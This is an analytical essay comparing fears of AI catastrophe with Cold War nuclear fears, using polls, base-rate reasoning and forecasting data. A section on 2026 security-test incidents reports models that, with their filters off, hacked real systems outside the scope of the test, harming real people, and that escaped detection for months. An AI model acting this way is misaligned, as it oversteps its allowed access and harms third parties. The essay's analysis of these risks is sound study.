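Young Americans are more negative about AI than older Americans. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 53 percent of people aged 18 to 29 expected negative effects from AI, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, nearly half of the youngest group thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that young adults' worry was still rising in June.

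These questions range from jobs to schoolwork, so they don't show that the young are more afraid of extinction. YouGov did ask about extinction in 2025, and 21 percent of the youngest adults picked AI from its list as a likely cause, compared with 11 percent of the oldest. But the young also picked nuclear war and climate change more often. YouGov recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

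On one measure, younger adults were calmer about AI than older adults. In a poll from around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults, but a majority of every age group thought it was moving too quickly. So the available evidence supports a generation gap in how people expect AI to affect ordinary life, but only weakly supports a gap in fear of catastrophe.

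### The gap between belief and priority

The Argument's poll suggests that the Cold War gap between belief and concern has returned with AI, and shows that gap within individual respondents. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI likely, and 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. Roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters. The figures are rounded, so even this small difference may not be real. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

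Jain's explanation is that the danger seems theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, a visible accident could move opinion quickly.

There are less striking explanations. The headline's "don't care" overstates the result, since voters can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. The question also set no deadline, so someone who expects extinction in 200 years has little reason to rank it above this year's rent. Others may have said "likely" to express dislike of AI companies, which would explain why the answer predicts so little else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

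As in the 1980s, people readily support policies that require nothing of them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent chose one of the two most cautious options, stopping or slowing down, which is coincidentally the same share that once favoured a nuclear freeze. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Pollsters could test whether Fiske's explanation for inaction, that people feel they have little influence, also holds for AI by asking those who expect a catastrophe whether they could do anything to change the odds.

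### What people who expect a catastrophe do

Economists studying the fear of nuclear war had telephone surveys that recorded both people's expectations and their saving, but the accounts of people changing their lives because of AI are anecdotes, mostly about people who work in the field. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, describes Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he stopped paying into a retirement account about a decade ago.

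虎嗅网's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese republication of an older Business Insider report by Rob Price, gives more examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money each year. A safety researcher using the name Henry thought there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had given up dating to focus on his work, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities, and was building a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, including three years of food. Others had frozen large numbers of eggs or decided that looks would soon matter more than intelligence.

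These people have made real sacrifices for their beliefs, which is good evidence that they are sincere but doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Reporters look for the researcher with a shelter rather than the colleague with an ordinary pension, just as reporters in 1962 found the students who fled to New England. When Annapurna (2026) asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many members expect AI to be very dangerous, the first two replies argued against stopping. One person was being more careful with money than before, and pointed out that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

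Someone who is 30 years from retirement and thinks there is some chance that a catastrophe will make the money useless before then can calculate how far they should change the amount they save.

| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Expected value of each dollar in the account | Equivalent cut in the yearly return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 cents | 0.35 percentage points |
| 50% | 50 cents | 2.3 percentage points |
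| 80% | 20 cents | 5.2 percentage points |

At 10 percent, the effect is smaller than the fees on many investment funds, so a person who sincerely believes in a 10 percent risk can keep saving without contradicting that belief. At 80 percent, it would cancel most of what people usually hope to earn from shares. Saving behaviour can therefore test the sincerity only of people with very high estimates. Even for them, the direction of the effect is uncertain, because someone who also fears losing a job to AI has a reason to save more.

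A useful survey would ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is by a fixed date, and ask separately about their saving, plans for children, career changes, donations and political activity. It would also have to ask about fear of unemployment, because researchers might otherwise mistake worry about work for expectation of catastrophe. Asking the same people again a year later would help show whether the belief came before the behaviour.

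### Lewis on the atomic age

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, discussed how to live with the threat of nuclear war in his essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", written in 1948, a year before the Soviet Union first tested a bomb. He argued that people should live as they would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague struck London almost every year, or in the Viking age, when raiders might land on any night. His readers already lived with cancer, air raids and road accidents, and all of them would die someday with or without the bomb. He thought it absurd to despair because scientists had added one more way to die early. If the bomb came, he wrote, people should be working, praying, teaching and bathing their children when it fell, rather than huddling together "like frightened sheep".

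This much-quoted passage is only the opening. Lewis goes on to argue that if nature is all there is, every civilization will eventually come to nothing, and the bomb can only change the date. He rejects that premise on religious grounds and concludes that survival should not come before everything else. A reader who doesn't share his faith can still take the practical advice, but loses much of his argument for it.

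Lewis compares nuclear war with ordinary dangers without estimating its chance, but the comparison works only if the risks are of similar size. An American aged 30 has very roughly a 0.15 percent chance of dying in the next year. The earlier estimate for a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people was 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year, and many such wars would leave most people alive, so for one person the bomb may have been one more risk among several. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) considers a much higher risk and still advises readers to make the most of the other 90 percent. But a 10 percent chance by 2030 is between 2 and 3 percent a year, well over ten times the 30-year-old's ordinary risk, so someone who accepts that figure can no longer treat AI as just another ordinary danger.

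Unlike extinction, plague and Viking raids left survivors. Anyone who cares about what happens after they die loses more from extinction than from their own early death, and Lewis's list of everyday dangers doesn't address that loss.

### The dispute over "You will be OK"

Around New Year 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a LessWrong post called "You will be OK" for young people frightened by AI. He based part of his case on the Cold War. Nuclear war either happens or it does not, he argued, and if it does not, people never feel it. Millions of Americans and Russians lived for decades knowing that they and everyone they knew could die at short notice, and most of them got on with their lives.

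One reader objected that nuclear war was a very poor example because it was a disaster for which preparation matters. The reader argued that it was always unlikely to kill everyone, and that simple precautions would have greatly improved a person's chances. The reader added that the United States normally has enough food in local stocks for six months to a year, and could have stretched this to two or three years fairly cheaply. Others doubted that this would have been enough if supply chains had collapsed for years, smoke had cooled the climate or farmers had run out of fertiliser.

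Preparation could have been worth the money even if it saved only a minority of people. If there was a 5 percent chance of a war that killed 300 million people, and shelters and food stores would have saved one in ten of them, the expected benefit was 1.5 million lives. The critic blamed the neglect partly on the belief that either nothing would happen or everyone would die. People who are sure they would die have no reason to ask for a shelter. The surveys fit this explanation, since by the early 1980s most Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor.

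The US government's plan to build fallout shelters for most of the population had fizzled out, and Barak conceded that this may have been a mistake. He also thought ordinary citizens should probably have done more for nuclear disarmament, and said he was not recommending an all-or-nothing attitude to governments. He maintained only that people should not have lived in constant fear, and his critic had never said they should.

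Whether calm leads to neglect remained in dispute. Among Cold War high school seniors, worry was associated with more interest in politics, while despair was associated with less. If the same is true of AI, telling frightened people that their situation is not hopeless could make them more active, while telling them that there is nothing to worry about could make them less active. The post's title is closer to the second message than its author's replies are.

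### Advice about feelings and claims about probability

The Cold War cannot support the prediction "You will be OK." People once lived calmly under the threat of nuclear war, which shows that calm is possible whatever the size of the threat. They could have been just as calm beforehand if nuclear war had broken out in 1983.

One way to tell advice from prediction is to ask whether the advice would still hold if the probability were different. Lewis's advice not to spend one's evenings thinking about bombs is as good when the risk is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent, because dread does not lower the risk. But advice to ignore the subject when voting, choosing a career or deciding how much to save relies on an estimate of the risk, even if the person giving it never states one.

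## Deciding how far the nuclear record applies to AI

Using the long nuclear peace as evidence about AI requires a class of cases that includes both. The obvious choice is feared man-made global catastrophes that did not happen, and the rule of succession turns a list of them into a probability. If nuclear war is the only case, the chance that the next feared catastrophe happens is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. With five cases it is one in seven, and with twenty it is one in 22. The estimate therefore depends on how many cases are listed, and the rule does not determine that number.

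*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists several panics that came to nothing. Four of them could be counted alongside the fear of nuclear war: a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, the belief in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, peak oil, and the energy crisis. Because famine and overpopulation were largely one fear, as were the two worries about energy, this gives three cases in total rather than five.

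| List | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance for the next case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war alone | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Nuclear war, food, energy | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The same fears counted as five | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Those five and the Second World War | 6 | 1 | 25% |
| Twenty fears that did not come true | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |

Many people in the 1930s feared another great war, and the war that came killed tens of millions. It is missing from the usual list only because the list excludes fears that came true. Miron's collection of failed forecasts has the same flaw. A fair list would include everything that people widely feared beforehand, whether or not it happened. Nobody keeps a register of old fears, so compiling such a list would take research.

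Nuclear war is also an odd entry because the weapons still exist and could yet be used. The rule gives a chance per case with no deadline, so "one in seven" could mean by 2030 or by 2300.

Other reference classes give very different answers. Someone who sees AI as a new general-purpose technology will compare it with electricity and computers, neither of which ended civilization. Someone who sees it as a possible rival to people may compare it with humans displacing other species, which suggests much greater danger. A sceptic might start from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct, but the same is true of every species alive today. The choice depends on which cases share the same causes as the risk from AI, and people disagree about which ones do.

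### How much a list of quiet cases should move an estimate

Laplace's rule starts from an average chance of one in two, which is why a single quiet case lowers it so much. Hardly anyone starts there with AI. A more realistic calculation treats a person's present estimate as if it came from some number of earlier cases, then adds the new ones. If the estimate is r and has the weight of m cases, n quiet cases lower it to rm/(m + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where r is one half and m is two.

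The new cases can count partially. If overpopulation resembles AI only slightly in its causes, it might count as a fifth of a case. The table starts from a 10 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and adds five cases in which the feared catastrophe did not happen.

| What the 10% estimate is worth | Five cases counted in full | Five cases counted at one fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cases (a hunch) | 2.9% | 6.7% |
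| 20 cases | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 cases | 9.5% | 9.9% |

The list of past fears matters most to someone with no other evidence. Anyone who has studied how AI systems behave, or who thinks the old fears had different causes, should change their estimate of the risk only a little. Five cases without a catastrophe are weak evidence even taken at face value, because a run of five would happen one time in 20 even if each case had carried a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

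The absence of nuclear war is evidence about AI only if some common cause affects both. Perhaps people who warn of catastrophe habitually exaggerate, or perhaps governments handle dangerous technology better than they appear to. But if the threat of retaliation prevented nuclear war, its absence is mostly evidence about retaliation, and if luck prevented it, the record gives no reassurance about other risks.

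### The case for discounting the warnings

The CSIS essay argues bluntly for discounting fears about AI, which it treats as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It suggests several reasons why these panics recur. Films about nuclear war taught audiences to expect disaster from uncontrolled science. Wars, financial crises and other failures undermined confidence that democracies could manage change. The internet gave rumour a huge audience, and companies and commentators found that frightening stories hold attention. The essay adds that exaggerated fear could lead to needless rules that slow economic growth and hurt poorer people most.

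The useful part of this argument is that people may raise an alarm whether or not the danger is real. Suppose they do so for 90 percent of real dangers and 60 percent of imaginary ones. Hearing an alarm then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.5, so someone who first put the probability at 2 percent should raise it to about 3 percent. If attention-seekers raised the alarm every time, hearing it should not change the estimate at all.

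But people can have reason to ignore an unreliable alarm even when the danger is real. The essay concludes that there is no danger without arguing for it, dismissing the question of whether the warnings are right with "since they are not". It also concedes that nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat", which makes nuclear war a poor example of a panic and weakens the rest of the list too. A sceptic in 1940 could have pointed to centuries of failed prophecies of doom and still been wrong about the bomb.

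A 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions was not far off, though the essay uses it as an example of a failed warning. The essay cites 7 million deaths from Covid-19 in three years, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

### Where the mechanisms differ

In October 1962 the warheads existed and everyone knew roughly what they would do, but not whether anyone would use them. With AI, people also disagree about whether developers will ever build a system capable of causing a global catastrophe. The risk is lower for anyone who doubts that they will, but years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence of safety. Most years since 1945 have tested whether people would use working nuclear weapons, but AI research had no comparable test in most years because no system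 at the time could have caused a catastrophe. With no informative years to count, the rule of succession gives a probability of one half, which is only its starting assumption.

A nuclear war also needs somebody to fire, and that person normally has strong reasons not to. In the AI scenario that many researchers fear most, a system pursues its task in a way its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe that nobody chose. Inadvertent nuclear war is the closest counterpart, so Petrov's false alarm is more relevant here than Kennedy's caution. But a false alarm had to pass through several people before a launch, whereas an AI agent can make a mistake and act on it within seconds. Copies of one model also share the same faults, so a thousand copies checking one another's work may all miss the same thing, much as four groups of airmen did with the missing cruise missiles in 2007. Deliberate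 misuse of AI is closer to a decision to launch, and threats of punishment could discourage it if the victims could tell who was responsible.

A nuclear attacker would face retaliation, but a company or government that builds an unsafe AI system does not. The builder gains customers or a military lead if the system works, while everyone shares the loss if it fails catastrophically. The builder may also believe that a rival would have caused the same disaster anyway.

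Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. In it, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this works far better if the company is at the front. Calvin had objected that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), replies that anyone who takes on such a dangerous project because others will do it anyway has an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

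Competition creates a problem even if every developer is sincere. Suppose five companies put the chance of disaster from a new system at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, and each would go ahead if its own estimate were below 3 percent. The most optimistic company goes ahead, and the other four estimates make no difference. Deterrence did not have this weakness, because each superpower's fear of the other restrained it no matter how optimistic it was about its own weapons.

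The contrast is only partial, because the superpowers signed agreements despite competing fiercely, and AI developers have shown some restraint. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders called for slower development.

The pace of change may be the most important difference. A submarine carrying long-range missiles posed much the same danger in 1985 as in 1975, so the earlier decade was a fair guide to the later one. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*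 (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this estimate a wide margin of error, from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and adds that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up.

When a danger is growing, past years without a catastrophe give little evidence about the risk in the next year. If a yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year, it adds up to about 3 percent over the first five years. An observer would very probably see no catastrophe in that time and might feel reassured, but the risk in the sixth year alone is 3.2 percent, more than in the first five years combined.

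Nuclear technology also changed quickly at first. Between 1945 and 1962, the superpowers moved from fission bombs to thermonuclear weapons and missiles that could cross an ocean. The worst crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, came after 17 years in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war. Those years are a closer match for AI than the decades that followed, when the arsenals grew but the basic technology was familiar.

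### The comparison with nuclear winter

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that people are comparing AI to the wrong nuclear danger. They were responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of leading figures in AI, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

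Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think comparing AI to nuclear war brings to mind the sudden destruction of a missile attack. They prefer a comparison to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate, harvests would fail, and famine could kill people far from any explosion. They expect AI to disrupt global systems through similarly uncertain chains of effects. They say some of these effects have already begun, including disinformation that spreads distrust and algorithms that increase political polarization. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

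This comparison better describes slow, cumulative harm and helps explain why estimates differ so much. Scientists still argue about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) asks whether anyone can identify a nuclear war small enough to avoid one. Two people can agree on the chance of a war and still differ tenfold on the chance that it kills most of humanity. Much of the argument about AI is likewise about how far damage would spread once it started.

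The nuclear record doesn't provide a base rate, because there has never been a nuclear winter. It also doesn't rule out a sudden AI catastrophe. Evidence that AI causes polarization has little bearing on whether a much more capable system could escape human control, and both could happen.

The two dangers may also be linked. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not launch missiles itself any time soon but is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. If so, AI adds to the yearly nuclear risk, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 becomes a less reliable guide to that risk as well.

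### Grading the security-test incidents of 2026

AI has now had near misses too. In 2026, several models entered or attacked real computer systems while developers or governments were testing the models' hacking skills. The questions used to grade the nuclear episodes also apply to these incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told, falsely, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In nine of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test, and these affected real people and organisations.

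| Question | Anthropic's four cases | The UK institute's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What set it off? | A misconfiguration connected the test to the internet | Testers allowed internet access on purpose |
| Which safeguards were off? | The filters that block hacking in released models | The same filters |
| What failed? | Isolation, the models' own restraint, early detection | The model's own restraint |
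| What still stood? | Limited ability, narrow tasks, later review by people | Limited ability, a narrow task, review by the testers |
| How good is the evidence? | Transcripts, which Anthropic reviewed itself | Transcripts, which the institute and Anthropic both reviewed |

The models' own restraint is the hardest safeguard to judge. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, stresses that no model decided to break out, and that the test environment had misled the models by accident. A soldier who fires live ammunition in what everyone has called a drill makes a different kind of mistake from one who ignores an order. Anthropic made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, which it later partly withdrew. By the end of August it was blaming poor security and two faults in the models, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)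 identifies as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK case helps decide between these explanations because nobody had connected that test to the internet by mistake. When the institute replayed the scenario for its October 2026 investigation, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. This is strong evidence that the simulation story was not the whole cause, at least for this model.

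Anthropic failed to detect one of its incidents, which happened in January, until August. Its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Finding an incident seven months late can prevent a repeat, but it is too late to limit the damage. The soldiers and officers who handled nuclear false alarms had only minutes to respond, but they knew at the time that something was happening.

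None of these incidents seems to have come close to a global catastrophe. The tasks were narrow, and the models lacked the abilities and opportunities to cause one. In terms of how close they came to catastrophe, they rank below the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. As failures of control they look more serious, closer to the loss of the cruise missiles in 2007.

The rate of these incidents again depends on the reference class. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anyone. The first search, limited to tests in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, found three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. In the UK test the rate was about one in five, though with only 43 runs the true rate for that set-up could be from about 11 to 35 percent. The UK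 figure is the most relevant for a model with an open connection, a hacking task and no filters. None of the three rates measures the chance that an ordinary user's request will lead to an attack.

Anthropic's four cases all came from one partner's tests and one kind of misconfiguration. Fixing that fault might have prevented all of them, so it would also be a mistake to treat them as independent warnings.

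### The case against discounting

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. Of these protections, limited capabilities may be the least likely to last. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

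Past AI systems were safe partly because they were weak, and this protection disappears as developers work hard to make them stronger. Nuclear safeguards such as radar networks and sceptical officers did not weaken each time someone built a better missile. This difference is the strongest reason not to take comfort about AI from the nuclear record. If a model's limits now stop 99 of every 100 actions that could lead to disaster, and a later model's limits stop only 90, the risk rises tenfold unless other safeguards improve.

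The science of measuring the danger is also young. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to test whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on safety tests because training has taught it to pass them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its automatic filters for eleven months.

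These points justify wide uncertainty, not a high estimate. Someone could accept all of them and still think catastrophe unlikely, because safeguards may improve or because the step from a hacked server to a global disaster may be very large. But they undermine any argument that the risk is low because nothing has happened yet. McNamara, for example, kept his low estimate for October 1962 only until he learned about the weapons in Cuba.

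Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Historians of Able Archer face a similar problem because the files they most need are still closed.

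### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known attempt to estimate the risks of both nuclear war and AI is now dated. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

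| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Median of specialists in the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one from AI, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no agreement on a base rate even for nuclear war, despite almost 80 years of history to draw on. The most common choice was zero. Others counted one or two uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, and one team noted that such choices could change the answer "by an order of magnitude, or even more".

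The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and that few people changed their minds. The estimates may partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

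The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than the choice of expert. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "one in a million" produced estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than asking for percentages. Specialists are probably less affected, but the tournament did not test this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and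 experts 8.6 percent.

These four results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. Scored in the same way as the old nuclear forecasts, but as one test, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four, rather than the roughly 65 that independent results would give. Even a factor of two is more than the 1.5 by which the absence of nuclear war favours a 2 percent forecast of war over a 33 percent one.

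This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust them on its danger. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. Both groups also expected too much of clean-energy technology, so they did not underrate all new inventions. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which should worry someone whose low risk estimate assumed slow progress, but it would matter much less to someone who expected even very capable systems to stay under control.

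A later study from the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. A reference class could not have settled this disagreement, because each group would have rejected the other's choice of cases.

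The main assessments of 2026 mostly avoid numbers. Anthropic and METR call the present risk "low", and Soares quotes Amodei as saying in September that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Such phrases are hard to score later. Two readers could both agree with METR that the risk is "low" when one takes the word to mean 1 percent and the other 0.01 percent. Assessments also cover different periods, since METR was judging the models of one summer and the tournament covered most of a century.
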